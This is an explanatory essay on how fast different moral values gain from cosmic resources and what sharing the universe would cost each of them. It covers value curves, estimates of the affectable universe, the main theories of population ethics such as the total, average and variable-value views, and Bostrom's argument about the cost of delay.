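# Satiable and resource-hungry values, and what it costs to share the cosmos

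## How returns to resources set the price of a share

Some ideals for the future need very little, while others could absorb everything there is. One person may be content with a free and happy society around a single star. Another may want as many happy lives as physics allows, which means using every reachable galaxy. If strangers take 99 percent of those galaxies, the first person loses nothing that matters to her, but the second loses about 99 percent of what he hoped for.

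The difference matters for how people with conflicting aims could divide the cosmos. Philosophers who work on population ethics, the branch of ethics that compares populations of different sizes, have disputed since the 1980s whether each further happy life adds as much value as the last. Writers on the long-term future have since turned that dispute into a question about bargains. They need to know a value system's returns to resources, meaning how much additional value, by that system's standards, comes from putting additional resources to their best use. "Resources" here covers matter, energy, space and time.

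A curve makes this exact. Let *s* be a share of the affectable universe, the part of the universe that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach or influence. Let *v*(*s*) be the value of the best future that someone could make with that share, judged by his or her own values. Set *v*(0) = 0 for holding nothing and *v*(1) = 1 for holding all of it. The price of settling for share *s* instead of everything is then

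1 − *v*(*s*).

A person with a 1 percent share loses 99 percent of the achievable value if *v*(0.01) = 0.01, but only 20 percent if *v*(0.01) = 0.8. The formula assumes that what the other parties do with the rest is neither good nor bad. The actual loss is smaller if they build something the person admires, and larger if they fill their galaxies with things the person abhors, in which case it can exceed 100 percent.

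### What the percentages mean

The claim that one future is "80 percent as good" as another has no obvious meaning, so it is usually defined using gambles. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a ranking of risky prospects meets four conditions, outcomes can be assigned values so that one prospect is better than another exactly when its expected value is higher. The ranking must cover every pair of prospects (completeness), and it must be transitive. It must also be continuous, meaning that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Finally, it must satisfy independence, meaning that mixing the same third prospect into two others, with the same probability, never reverses their order.

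The theorem originally concerned a single person's preferences. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), a series of essays from the research organisation Forethought, applies it to the goodness of whole futures. In the essay "No Easy Eutopia", by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, human extinction has value 0 and a "best feasible future", one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, has value 1. The value of any other future *F*, written *v*(*F*), is the probability *p* at which getting *F* for certain is as good as a gamble that gives the best feasible future with probability *p* and extinction otherwise.

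"A 1 percent share is worth 1 percent" means that a person is indifferent between that share for certain and a 1 percent chance of everything, with nothing otherwise. If the same share is worth 80 percent, the person would give it up only for a better than 80 percent chance of everything. The value of a share therefore sets a threshold for conflict. Someone who would win everything with probability *p* by refusing to share does better by accepting share *s* whenever its value, *v*(*s*), is greater than *p*.

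Some moral outlooks have no such curve. A person may hold that some pairs of futures can't be compared, which violates completeness, or may reject the idea of impartial goodness altogether. MacAskill and Moorhouse set these outlooks aside without calling them unreasonable. For people who hold them, the question "what fraction of the value would you lose?" may have no answer.

### How much there is to share

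Because the expansion of space is accelerating, light that leaves Earth today will never get beyond a certain sphere. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed the name "affectable universe" for the region inside it. In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), Ord put the sphere's radius at 16.5 billion light years, measured by where galaxies are now. Fewer than 5 percent of the galaxies that astronomers can currently observe lie inside it. Ord calculated that it contains about 17.5 billion galaxies, which he rounded up to 20 billion because the count is uncertain, and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars.

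*Better Futures* uses figures of 20 billion galaxies and 10²² stars for the affectable universe, and the rest of this report does the same. On those figures, the Milky Way is one 20-billionth of the total, and the Sun is one part in 10²². A 1 percent share is 200 million galaxies, and a 0.01 percent share is 2 million.

Published estimates of what a civilisation could settle are lower, since no ship travels at the speed of light. The reachable volume grows with the cube of speed, so by Ord's estimate a top speed of a tenth of light speed leaves only a thousandth as much matter within reach. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, calculated that probes launched at 99 percent of light speed could reach 4.13 billion galaxies, compared with 762 million at 80 percent and 116 million at 50 percent. Their totals are low partly because they counted only bright galaxies, and partly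 because their probes coast and lose speed as space expands, whereas Ord let ships speed up again along the way. Gott, Jurić, Schlegel and colleagues (2005), in *A Map of the Universe*, estimated that Earth's radio signals will eventually pass about 2 × 10²¹ stars.

The boundary exists only if the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating, as the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) explains. The standard model attributes the acceleration to a dark energy of constant density. However, *DESI DR2 Results II* (2025), an analysis of more than 14 million galaxies and quasars, found that a dark energy that changes over time fits the combined data better, with a significance of 2.8 to 4.2 standard deviations depending on the supernova sample. Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) reported that the final results of the Dark Energy Survey do not quite fit the leading theory either.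 Ord noted that the number of reachable galaxies stays finite under moderate departures from the standard model, but that the limit disappears if the acceleration does not last.

Most of this uncertainty does not affect the price of a share. Someone who values every galaxy equally loses 99 percent of the total by accepting 1 percent, whether the total is 20 billion galaxies or 116 million. Even 1 percent of 116 million is more than a million galaxies, far more than a one-star ideal requires.

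By Ord's figures, the affectable universe loses about three galaxies a year to expansion, or one part in 5 billion of its volume. At that rate, it would take about 50 million years to shrink by 1 percent. For someone who values every galaxy equally, giving 1 percent of them to a neighbour is about as bad as setting out 50 million years late.

### Five curves

The table gives the value of two shares on five simple curves. The last column gives the share that brings half the achievable value. The price of a share is 100 percent minus its value.

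| Curve | *v*(*s*) | Value of a 1% share | Value of a 0.01% share | Share worth half of everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | *s* | 1% | 0.01% | 50% |
| Square root | √*s* | 10% | 1% | 25% |
| Logarithmic, *K* = 10¹⁰ | ln(1 + *Ks*) / ln(1 + *K*) | about 80% | about 60% | about 0.001% |
| Exponential, *k* = 1,000 | (1 − e^(−*ks*)) / (1 − e^(−*k*)) | about 99.995% | about 9.5% | about 0.07% |
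| Threshold | 0 below one star, 1 from one star up | 100% | 100% | one star |

A value is linear if doubling the resources doubles the value that can be achieved, at every scale that matters. It is concave if each further unit of resources adds less than the one before, as with square root, logarithmic and exponential curves. A value is bounded if it has a ceiling that no amount of resources can exceed. Concave values can be unbounded, since square roots and logarithms keep growing forever, though more and more slowly. The exponential curve is bounded, and so is a threshold value, which the first star satisfies completely.

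The logarithmic row is easy to check by hand. With *K* = 10¹⁰, a 1 percent share makes *Ks* equal to 10⁸, and ln(10⁸) is eight tenths of ln(10¹⁰). Cutting the share by another factor of a hundred lowers the value by another two tenths of the total. The value falls more steeply near the bottom of the curve, where a single galaxy is worth about 1.8 percent of the whole.

On the exponential curve, by contrast, a 1 percent share makes the exponent *ks* equal to 10, and e^(−10) is about 0.000045, so almost none of the value is missing. At 0.01 percent the exponent is only 0.1, and more than nine tenths of the value is gone. Someone with this curve would lose almost nothing by giving up 99 percent of the universe, but would strongly resist giving up the last 1 percent. Below about 0.01 percent the curve is nearly straight, so cutting the share to a tenth cuts the value to roughly a tenth. Whether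 such a person is easy to satisfy therefore depends on which shares are on offer.

Concavity guarantees only that *v*(*s*) is at least *s*, because a concave curve that runs from 0 to 1 never dips below the straight line between its ends. A concave value therefore never loses more from sharing than a linear one, but its curve can lie arbitrarily close to that line. With *k* = 1 instead of *k* = 1,000, the exponential curve is still concave and still has a ceiling, yet a 1 percent share is worth just 1.6 percent. The square root curve bends visibly, but a 1 percent share still means losing 90 percent of the value. Sharing loses little value when the curve flattens early, and the last column of the table roughly measures how early it does.

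A value is satiable if a tiny share of cosmic resources can achieve most of what it could ever achieve. It is resource-hungry if it is linear or nearly so, which means giving up resources reduces what it achieves roughly in proportion. Whether a value has a ceiling doesn't determine which kind it is. The logarithmic value is satiable at a 1 percent share even though it has no ceiling. The exponential value with *k* = 1 does have a ceiling, but it is resource-hungry because the affectable universe has too few resources to approach that ceiling.

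MacAskill and Moorhouse rely on the same point when they argue that a ceiling on value must be low to make any practical difference. Everyday intuition, if one trusts it, suggests a low ceiling. They describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people at any time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that harms no one, with minimal animal suffering. This is in effect a society confined to about one solar system. If it already achieves half of all possible value, an exponential curve that fits this judgement needs a *k* of about 7 × 10²¹, and a 0.01 percent share of resources is then indistinguishable in value from the whole.

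Moorhouse and MacAskill's own summary, *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, tests that intuition with a choice between common-sense utopia for certain and a 10 percent chance of a truly best-case future, with extinction in a few hundred years otherwise. They report a strong intuitive preference for the sure thing, which puts its value above 0.1. On a linear curve, one star system out of 10²² can be worth no more than about 10⁻²². The two values differ by a factor of at least 10²¹, and adjusting the exact shape of a nearly straight line can't close that gap. They conclude that the intuition is mistaken, but a reader who trusts it more than they do has a reason to think that value flattens very early.

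Returns could also increase. On the curve *v*(*s*) = *s*², a 1 percent share is worth 0.01 percent as much as the whole, so sharing loses even more value than on the linear curve. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider such values very implausible, since someone who held them would accept a high risk of extinction for a chance of settling space slightly faster. Even for total utilitarians, who add up wellbeing, returns can rise or fall at some scales for practical reasons. For example, a larger economy gains from specialisation and trade. At the largest scales, though, matter is spread roughly evenly through space, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect each additional region to support about as much value as the last.

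### Strength, power and permission

The curve describes only the shape of a value. Setting *v*(1) = 1 for everyone is a convention, and it does not show that everyone has equally much at stake. The table compares each value with its own best case, so it does not show that someone who loses 90 percent on a square-root curve suffers a greater loss than someone who loses 20 percent on a logarithmic one.

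MacAskill and Moorhouse show that the convention can badly mislead someone who is unsure which value is right and wants to weigh several. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the affectable universe was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. Suppose a person had set the distance between extinction and the best feasible future at 1 for both a linear value and a bounded one. When she learned of the discovery, she would have had to cut the weight of the linear value, in choices about effects of a known size, to less than a billionth of what it was. That seems absurd, as MacAskill and Moorhouse say.

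Other ways of setting the scale lead to different conclusions. Their worked example splits a person's confidence evenly among three views: one without limits, one with both a ceiling and a floor, and one with a ceiling but no floor. A cautious option offers a 90 percent chance of common-sense utopia, with 5 percent each for a near-best future and extinction. A bolder option offers a 70 percent chance of a near-best future, a 20 percent chance of extinction and a 10 percent chance of dystopia.

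If all three views are scaled to have the same difference in value between extinction and the best future, the cautious option is much better than the bold one. The bold option is then far worse than extinction, because on the view without a floor, the worst future is 10,000 times as bad as the best one is good. If the views are instead scaled to have equal variance across possible outcomes, the two options are nearly tied. MacAskill and Moorhouse also try matching the views in pairs where they seem to agree. For example, two views that both count suffering linearly should agree on how bad a given amount of it is. With this method, the bold option is much better than the cautious one.

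They tentatively conclude that, among outcomes better than extinction, more is at stake on the unlimited view than on the bounded ones. But they also record the reply that someone who holds an unlimited view, and does not yet know what the world is like, would want it to have the most influence in worlds where far more value is within reach than in this one. That could leave it with very little influence here. Nobody has a settled method for such comparisons, and anyone who argues that the resource-hungry deserve more because they "lose more" has to supply one.

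A person's value curve describes how much a share is worth to them, but it does not determine their power to get one. People with linear values may be a small group without ships, or they may control the first fleet to leave the solar system. MacAskill and Moorhouse also see no reason to expect people with correct moral views to do better in a contest of force. The shape of people's curves does affect what they would risk in such a contest, so any split between a satiable and a linear party depends on both their curves and their chances of winning.

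Finally, how someone ranks outcomes does not settle how they think they should act. Someone may judge a small chance of a vast future better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia, and still think it wrong to stake other people's lives on it. MacAskill and Moorhouse say explicitly that a linear view of value is compatible with a prohibition on such gambles. Likewise, a person with linear values may accept a 1 percent share, knowing that he gives up the other 99 percent, because he gave his word or thinks that others have a right to the rest. A person whose ideal needs only one star would lose nothing by that ideal if she signed away other galaxies, but she may still refuse if she believes that the new owner would be cruel to whoever lives there.

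## Theories that limit the value of numbers, from 1983

On most moral theories, a galaxy's value depends largely on who could live there. Suppose each star could support a common-sense utopia of a hundred billion people. An average galaxy has about 500 billion stars, so settling one more makes room for about 5 × 10²² people. Whether the second galaxy is worth as much as the first depends on whether extra people keep adding value when a great many already exist, and population ethicists disagree about that.

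One example can illustrate all the main theories. Ten billion people each have a lifetime welfare of 10, on a scale where life stops being worth living at 0. The population doubles to 20 billion at the same welfare, then grows to 10²⁰, enough to fill a billion solar systems as populous as common-sense utopia. In the table, *n* is the number of people and *w* is the welfare of each.

| Theory | Value | 10 billion | 20 billion | 10²⁰ | Returns to numbers |
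|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | *nw* | 10¹¹ | 2 × 10¹¹ | 10²¹ | Linear |
| Average | *w* | 10 | 10 | 10 | Flat |
| Critical level, α = 2 | *n*(*w* − α) | 8 × 10¹⁰ | 1.6 × 10¹¹ | 8 × 10²⁰ | Linear |
| Variable value, *c* = 10¹⁰ | *wc*(1 − e^(−*n*/*c*)) | 6.3 × 10¹⁰ | 8.6 × 10¹⁰ | 10¹¹ | Concave, bounded |
| Geometrism, *r* ≈ 1 + 10⁻¹⁰ | *w*(1 + 1/*r* + 1/*r*² + …), *n* terms | 6.3 × 10¹⁰ | 8.6 × 10¹⁰ | 10¹¹ | Concave, bounded |
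| Limit on quantity in one period, *L* = 10¹¹ | *nw* or *L*, whichever is less | 10¹¹ | 10¹¹ | 10¹¹ | Linear, then flat |
| Person-affecting, first ten billion exist anyway | *w* × 10¹⁰ | 10¹¹ | 10¹¹ | 10¹¹ | Flat |

The constants are illustrative. Each theory has its own scale, so comparisons make sense along a row but not down a column.

### The total view and the Repugnant Conclusion

The total view ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's welfare. Doubling the number of equally happy people doubles the value, whether there were ten billion of them to start with or 10²⁰. If twice the resources support twice the people, value grows in proportion to resources.

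Philosophers looked for alternatives to the total view mainly because of what Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), called the Repugnant Conclusion. The total view implies that for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. For example, 10²⁰ people at welfare 0.001 have a total welfare of 10¹⁷, a million times the total of ten billion people at welfare 10.

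Parfit conceded that nobody with a fixed stock of resources could face this choice, because spreading them so thinly would not produce the most happiness. He still thought the case was a fair test, because anyone can imagine a great many drab lives. His concession means that a total utilitarian given a galaxy need not fill it with people barely glad to be alive. She would look for the combination of population size and quality of life that produced the most total happiness, and a second galaxy used the same way would double that total.

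Some philosophers accept the conclusion. In *Population axiology*, a survey of the field, Greaves cites Torbjörn Tännsjö and Michael Huemer, who attribute the feeling of repugnance to bias. In *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, a review of that book, Plant (2023) notes that MacAskill and 28 others signed a public statement saying that implying the conclusion is not a decisive reason to reject a theory. Plant adds that many philosophers still regard the total view as a non-starter.

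### Averages and critical levels

Average utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the average welfare of everyone who ever lives. More people at the same level add nothing, so extra resources matter only if they make lives better. This avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, but Parfit thought it gave too little weight to numbers. It implies that a world where only Eve and Adam live, and have wonderful lives, is better than one where a billion billion other people also live and are almost as happy. In another of his cases, Hell Three, tyrants torment nearly everyone and truthfully promise that any new children will suffer slightly less. Having those children would raise the average, so on this view it would make the outcome better.

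An average utilitarian has flat returns to resources, so she needs few herself, but she has a strong interest in how others use theirs. Suppose she settles 10¹⁸ people at welfare 10 in 1 percent of a region, and the owners of the rest add 9.9 × 10¹⁹ people at welfare 1. Everyone has a life worth living, yet the average falls from 10 to 1.09, so by her standards the outcome has lost 89 percent of its value.

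The average view also implies the Sadistic Conclusion, that adding people with terrible lives can be better than adding people whose lives are worth living. Adding 20 billion people at welfare 1 to the happy ten billion cuts the average to 4, while adding one billion at −10 cuts it only to about 8.2. The average view therefore favours adding the billion miserable lives.

Critical-level views subtract a constant, α, from each person's welfare and add up the results. If α is 2, someone at 10 counts for 8, while someone at 1 counts for −1 despite having a life worth living. The drab population at 0.001 becomes a catastrophe instead of an improvement. The critical level affects how much a galaxy is worth and which lives should fill it, but returns stay linear because each additional galaxy of good lives is worth as much as the last.

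A milder form of the Repugnant Conclusion survives, since 10²⁰ people at 2.001 outrank the happy ten billion. The Sadistic Conclusion also survives. In the choice above, adding the 20 billion people at welfare 1 subtracts 20 billion units of value, while adding the billion people at −10 subtracts only 12 billion. Greaves describes a dilemma in which a low critical level leaves something close to the Repugnant Conclusion, while a high one makes it bad to create fairly good lives. *The structure of critical sets* (Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, 2025) examines versions that use an interval of levels instead of a single one.

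### Variable value and geometrism

Many people think an extra person matters more when few exist than when many do. In *Value and population size*, Hurka (1983) set out principles that capture this thought and argued that in a wide range of cases they have more attractive consequences than the total or average principle. In Greaves's notation, a population's value is its average welfare multiplied by *g*(*n*), a function that keeps rising with population size *n*, but ever more slowly, and approaches a ceiling.

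The table uses *g*(*n*) = *c*(1 − e^(−*n*/*c*)), with *c* equal to 10 billion. The theory behaves like the total view when *n* is far below *c*, because *g*(*n*) is close to *n*, and like the average view when *n* is far above *c*, because *g*(*n*) barely increases. Doubling the population from 10 billion to 20 billion raises its value by 37 percent, and multiplying the population by a further five billion adds only another 16 percent. A single star with 100 billion people achieves more than 99.99 percent of the maximum value for a given level of welfare.

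This makes the value extremely satiable, but only because *c* is so low. If *c* were 10³³, about the number of people that 10²² such stars could hold at once, the value would be resource-hungry. The intuition about crowded and empty worlds suggests that *c* is low but doesn't give a specific number.

If *c* is ten billion, the value of the drab population can never exceed ten million, while the value of the happy one is 63 billion, so the Repugnant Conclusion does not follow. However, the Sadistic Conclusion does follow, because adding 20 billion people at welfare 1 lowers the value from 63 billion to 38 billion, while adding the billion miserable people lowers it only to 55 billion.

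Ng (1989), in *What should we do about future generations?*, showed that two attractive principles together imply the Repugnant Conclusion. Mere Addition holds that adding people with lives worth living, who affect nobody else, does not make an outcome worse. Non-Antiegalitarianism holds that, for a fixed number of people, an equal distribution with a higher total is better than an unequal one with a lower total. Suppose 10²⁰ people at 0.001 are added to the happy ten billion. By Mere Addition, the outcome is no worse. If everyone is then moved to 0.0011, the total rises and the distribution becomes equal, so the outcome is better by Non-Antiegalitarianism. If the ranking is complete and transitive, the huge population at 0.0011 is therefore better than the original ten billion.

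Ng's own version of the limit, "number-dampened" total utility, violates Mere Addition in cases where he found that principle less compelling. But he found the Repugnant Conclusion compelling and thought impartial comparisons should use the total principle instead.

Sider (1991), in *Might theory X be a theory of diminishing marginal value?*, showed that a theory of diminishing value can keep Mere Addition. On the theory now called geometrism, people with positive welfare line up from best off to worst off, and each person's welfare counts a little less than that of the person ahead:

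*w*₁ + *w*₂/*r* + *w*₃/*r*² + …

Here *r* is slightly greater than 1. People with negative welfare form a second line, worst off first, and the total is the two sums added together. If everyone has the same positive welfare, the total approaches *w* × *r*/(*r* − 1), so the table shows the same figures for geometrism as for variable value. An extra life worth living always adds something, so the theory avoids both the Sadistic and the Repugnant Conclusion.

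The drawback of geometrism is that it favours inequality. In Greaves's example, Jim has a welfare of 100 and Bob has 20. With *r* = 1.5 for easy arithmetic, their combined value is 113.3. Putting both at 65 makes them equal and raises their total welfare from 120 to 130, yet the value falls to 108.3. Greaves notes that Sider offered the theory only as a counterexample, not as a serious candidate.

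There is little room for a better compromise. *Revisiting variable-value population principles* cites a theorem by the economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson that, under a mild regularity condition, no theory that is utilitarian when the number of people is fixed can avoid both conclusions. In *Calibrating variable-value population ethics*, Spears and Stefánsson (2021) assumed that at least a few mere additions are not bad, and combined this with plausible estimates of how many people will ever live and how well. They argued that variable value views then have implications that should trouble anyone who rejects the total view because they find it repugnant.

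### What a limit implies when lives are bad

Parfit considered a different kind of limit, one on the value of quantity in any given period. He distinguished the quality of lives from the quantity of happiness, or of whatever else makes life worth living. He suggested that most people who accept such a limit would say that a world of several billion people had already practically reached it.

In his example of diminishing value without a limit, successive lives are worth 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, whereas the series 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on never adds up to more than 2. On the first series, ten billion lives are worth about 23.6 and 10²⁰ are worth about 46.6, so losing all but one ten-billionth of the larger population removes only about half the value. The Repugnant Conclusion still follows in principle. If value is welfare times this sum, drab lives with welfare of 0.001 eventually outweigh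 the happy ten billion, but only once their number is more than 100,000 digits long. A value can therefore be satiable at every physically possible scale and still imply the Repugnant Conclusion.

Parfit's main objection to a limit concerned suffering. He compared Hell One, where ten innocent people each endure agony for fifty years, with Hell Two, where ten million endure it for one day less. Hell Two seems far worse, but if the badness of suffering has a limit, extra victims eventually stop mattering. Parfit found that much harder to believe than the Repugnant Conclusion. The variable value formula has the same problem, since its ceiling makes 10²⁰ people at welfare −10 slightly less bad than a trillion at −10.01.

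A natural fix is to limit the value of happiness and leave the badness of suffering unlimited. Suppose that one person in every ten billion has a disease that gives them a welfare of −10, a life worse than nothing, and that everyone else has a welfare of 10. By the table's figures, a population of ten billion is clearly good. A population of 10²⁰ includes ten billion sufferers, and their total welfare of −10¹¹ cancels the maximum value of everyone else's happiness. Beyond that, each additional galaxy makes things worse, no matter how well nearly everyone in it lives.

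Because the limit applies to each period separately, the same 10²⁰ lives would make an outcome very bad if they all took place in one century, but very good if they were spread over ten billion centuries, with ten billion people in each. Parfit called this the Absurd Conclusion. Someone with such a view would see little value in having more people at once but would value every further century, so they would still value resources that could prolong civilisation.

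Parfit gave up the limit and considered two replacements. One is a "Valueless Level", below which extra lives add no value and above which their value has no limit. The other, the Lexical View, holds that no number of mediocre lives is worth as much as one blissful life. On both views, additional excellent lives always add value, so neither sets a general ceiling on the worth of galaxies. Parfit found that both imply weaker versions of the conclusions he wanted to avoid, and was satisfied with neither. *What's really wrong with the limited quantity view* (2001) argues that his case against the limit fails, but raises a broader objection to the limit and to many other utilitarian views.

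### Making people happy and making happy people

In 1973 the philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that we are "in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Theories that follow this idea are called person-affecting. On one version, necessitarianism, the only people who count are those who will exist whichever option is chosen. If the first ten billion people in the example will exist anyway, the other 10²⁰ add no value. Extra resources matter only if they benefit those ten billion, who could hardly use many galaxies.

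Many people who share this intuition also hold what Parfit and others call the Asymmetry, the view that there is strong reason not to create a miserable person but little or no reason to create a happy one. On this view, the happy lives in a settled galaxy can never make things better, but even one miserable life there makes things worse. McMahan (1981), in *Problems of Population Theory*, found that Narveson could not defend both halves of the Asymmetry while also maintaining that being brought into existence can neither benefit nor harm anyone.

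Neutrality is hard to state without contradiction. It cannot mean that adding someone leaves the outcome exactly as good as before, because, as Greaves explains, following John Broome, adding a person at welfare 5 would then be as good as adding the same person at 100. Leaving some people out of the count brings other problems. If all future people will live in bliss under one policy and in hell under another, a theory that counts only people alive now ranks the two equally. Another problem is Parfit's case of Depletion, in which a society uses up its resources and life is much worse for centuries than it could have been. But the policy also changes which people are born, so nobody who ever lives is worse off because of it.

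Other versions measure how far each existing person falls short of the best life available to them, or treat outcomes with different populations as incomparable. Under the first approach, the ranking of outcomes can change when another option becomes available. Under the second, a share of the universe has no value curve if it changes who exists. Plant points out that philosophers such as Johann Frick and Melinda Roberts have nonetheless defended views close to neutrality.

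### Separability and the ancient Egyptians

The total and critical-level views both satisfy separability, the principle that the value of what happens in one region does not depend on what exists elsewhere. If *V*(*m*) is the value of *m* galaxies settled in exactly the same way, separability implies that each additional galaxy adds the same value, so *V*(*m*) = *m* × *V*(1), a straight line. If *V*(*m*) is not a straight line, the value of settling a galaxy depends on how many others are inhabited, even if nobody will ever see or reach them. A theory that gives every extra galaxy zero value can satisfy separability, but one that gives extra people positive but diminishing value cannot.

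This argument defines value by preferences between gambles. Someone could rank outcomes that are sure to happen exactly as the total view does, yet put an upper limit on the value of the total when choosing between gambles. Separability would then hold for choices between sure outcomes but fail for gambles.

McMahan gave an early version of the best-known argument for separability. He objected that, on the average view, whether to have a child now depends partly on how many people lived in the Stone Age and how well off they were. Parfit later made the same point with ancient Egypt. Suppose a hundred billion other people ever live, and historians put their average welfare at 9. A child with a welfare of 10 would raise the average. If new excavations showed that the Egyptians had been so happy that the true average was 11, the same child would lower it, so on the average view having the child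 would make the world worse. Parfit objected that "research in Egyptology cannot be relevant" to the decision. Variable value views face the same objection, because they behave like the average view when populations are large.

The average could leave out the Egyptians by counting only people alive after a decision, but then killing everyone except the happiest would be an improvement. Counting all present and future people avoids that, but in one of Parfit's cases it would then be better if every nation except France died out, because the French are the best off. McMahan tested averages restricted to people whose welfare is known. In his example, a society can add either 100,000 people at welfare 5 or 1,000 people at 50. Adding the smaller group is better if the average also covers 10,000 known living people at welfare 1, but adding the larger group becomes better once a million known people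 from the recent past, also at 1, are included. Parfit's limit on quantity avoids the Egyptian problem because it applies separately to each period, but this separation leads to the Absurd Conclusion.

Another response accepts that the value of a life depends on how many others there are. Anyone who thinks an eleventh person matters more in a world of ten than one more person does in a world of a hundred billion already believes this. Diminishing value starts from that belief, so pointing out that the view violates separability does not by itself refute it. The Egyptian case is most damaging to theories on which strangers in the past can turn a good addition into a bad one. On geometrism, happy Egyptians can reduce how much a happy child adds, but they can never make the child's existence bad.

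Defenders can also say that every theory has to give up something plausible, since Arrhenius (2000) proved that no theory can meet all of a set of conditions that each seem necessary for an adequate theory. Someone who cannot accept the Repugnant Conclusion may find separability the easiest thing to give up. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026) proposes a theory based on variety and argues that it violates separability more mildly than other such theories do. But giving up separability need not lead to a low ceiling on value in practice. Tarsney and Thomas show in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* that many non-additive theories come to agree with an additive one when enough people exist whom our choices cannot affect.

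## The case that utilitarian value is linear in cosmic resources, from 2003

On the total view, value is linear in cosmic resources only if a second galaxy can support about as much happiness as the first. Linearity therefore depends on physics and engineering as well as ethics. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many lives the stars could support and how much value is lost by leaving them unused.

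### Lives per star and the cost of delay

Bostrom assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains about 10¹³ stars. For his most cautious estimate, he assumed that an average star could sustain 10 billion biological humans, for a total of 10²³ people at once. For a bolder estimate, he assumed that people could also live as computer simulations. If one star could power 10⁴² operations a second and a human brain performs at most 10¹⁷, each star could power 10²⁵ simulated minds, and the supercluster 10³⁸.

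If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay in settling the supercluster means 10³⁸ fewer digital lives, or about 10²⁹ fewer for each second of delay. On the biological estimate, the loss is more than ten trillion lives a second. Bostrom also mentioned a speculative figure of 10⁴⁶ lives a century, but did not rely on it because it depends on people being able to make good use of all the energy now going to waste.

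Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should put safety first, even though these numbers seem to be a reason to hurry. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay wastes only a small fraction of what they offer. If a billion usable years lie ahead, a delay of 10 million years wastes 1 percent of the total. Cutting the risk of never settling space by one percentage point gains just as much. Bostrom estimated that a one-percentage-point cut in "existential risk", the risk of extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of potential, is worth a delay of over 10 million years. Christiano (2013), in *Astronomical waste*, put the yearly loss from delay at no more than about one part in 10 billion, which would raise that figure to 100 million years.

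Safety would also come first if value were concave in resources, since a concave value never loses more from a smaller share than a linear one does. Linearity instead supports the claim that settling the whole supercluster is worth vastly more than settling one star.

Bostrom named two conditions for the loss from delay to be as large as he calculated. One person's welfare must not count for less because many others are happy, and future welfare must not count for less because it comes later. He thought both could be relaxed somewhat. Part of what is good might be diversity, which may become harder to increase as the population grows, but his argument still holds if some other significant part adds up person by person. The loss from sharing can also be large when only part of value is linear in resources. Someone whose value is half linear and half satisfied by a single star would lose 49.5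 percent of it by accepting a 1 percent share.

### Copying the best arrangement

In 2012 the researcher Carl Shulman coined the word "hedonium" for the extreme case. The Effective Altruism Forum entry *Hedonium* defines it as the arrangement of the universe's resources optimised for producing pleasure. Knutsson (2017) explains that Shulman measured pleasure per joule of energy or per computation, on hardware designed to produce as much pleasure as possible. The total is what counts, so many mild pleasures would be better than a few intense ones if they added up to more per joule.

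Suppose that engineers have found the best arrangement for one galaxy. The laws of physics are the same everywhere, so a similar galaxy can hold a copy. By separability, the copy adds as much value as the original. The best use of two galaxies is therefore worth at least twice the best use of one. If *V*(*m*) is the value of the best use of *m* similar galaxies, then

*V*(2*m*) ≥ 2*V*(*m*).

This rules out diminishing returns but allows increasing ones, because two galaxies together might achieve something that neither could alone. Linearity requires the further premise that no arrangement, at any scale, can exceed some maximum value per galaxy, *b*. *V*(*m*) is then at most *bm*. Value per galaxy may rise with scale at first, but once it is close to *b* it can barely rise further.

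Someone deciding whether to share needs to know how large a region must be to get close to *b*. If one galaxy is enough, a 1 percent share, or 200 million galaxies, is worth almost exactly 1 percent of the whole. If the best arrangement needs half the affectable universe, the same share could be worth much less than 1 percent.

The value of the copies must also add up in choices between gambles. It does under risk-neutral total utilitarianism, which *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* gives as its example of a view with no upper limit on value.

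In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett 2025), MacAskill pointed out that on a linear view, some use of resources yields the most value per unit, and everything should go to that use. The value of a future is then the quantity of resources multiplied by how efficiently people use them. Using the whole universe at 1 percent efficiency is only as good as using 1 percent of it at full efficiency. MacAskill thought it plausible that only a tiny fraction of possible uses come close to the best one. If so, a total utilitarian has as much reason to care about how people use their galaxies as about who owns them.

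Knutsson doubts that pleasure comes in units that anyone could count per joule. He asks whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient, and points out that the question has no clear meaning until someone defines a unit of each. This is a serious problem for Shulman's question of whether a joule can produce as much pain as pleasure. It is less of a problem for the copying argument, which assumes only that two identical arrangements contain twice as much value as one, whatever the unit. But without a measure of pleasure, nobody could tell which arrangement to copy. Philosophers also dispute whether an exact duplicate of a life is worth as much as the original.

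### Fixed and growing populations

Most people get less from each extra dollar as they grow richer, which seems to count against linear returns. In the 2025 discussion, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen assumed that a fixed population would get less value from each additional unit of resources. He wrote that doubling the population might double the value, but it was not clear to him that this amounts to doubling the resources. MacAskill replied that twice as many people would need twice as many resources.

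An example shows how both can be right. Suppose someone with *x* units of resources has a welfare of √*x* − 1. Life is worth living above one unit, and each further unit adds less welfare than the one before. A total utilitarian who can choose the size of the population does best by giving everyone four units, which makes each person's welfare 1. With 4,000 units, she creates 1,000 people, and total welfare is 1,000.

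If resources increase a hundredfold and the population stays at 1,000, each person has 400 units and a welfare of 19, for a total of 19,000. If the population instead grows to 100,000, the total is 100,000. The original 4,000 units, now 1 percent of the stock, are worth about 5 percent of the maximum to someone who cares only about the first thousand people, and exactly 1 percent to someone who values new people equally. Diminishing returns within each life determine how many people the latter should create, but total value by her standard still grows in proportion to resources.

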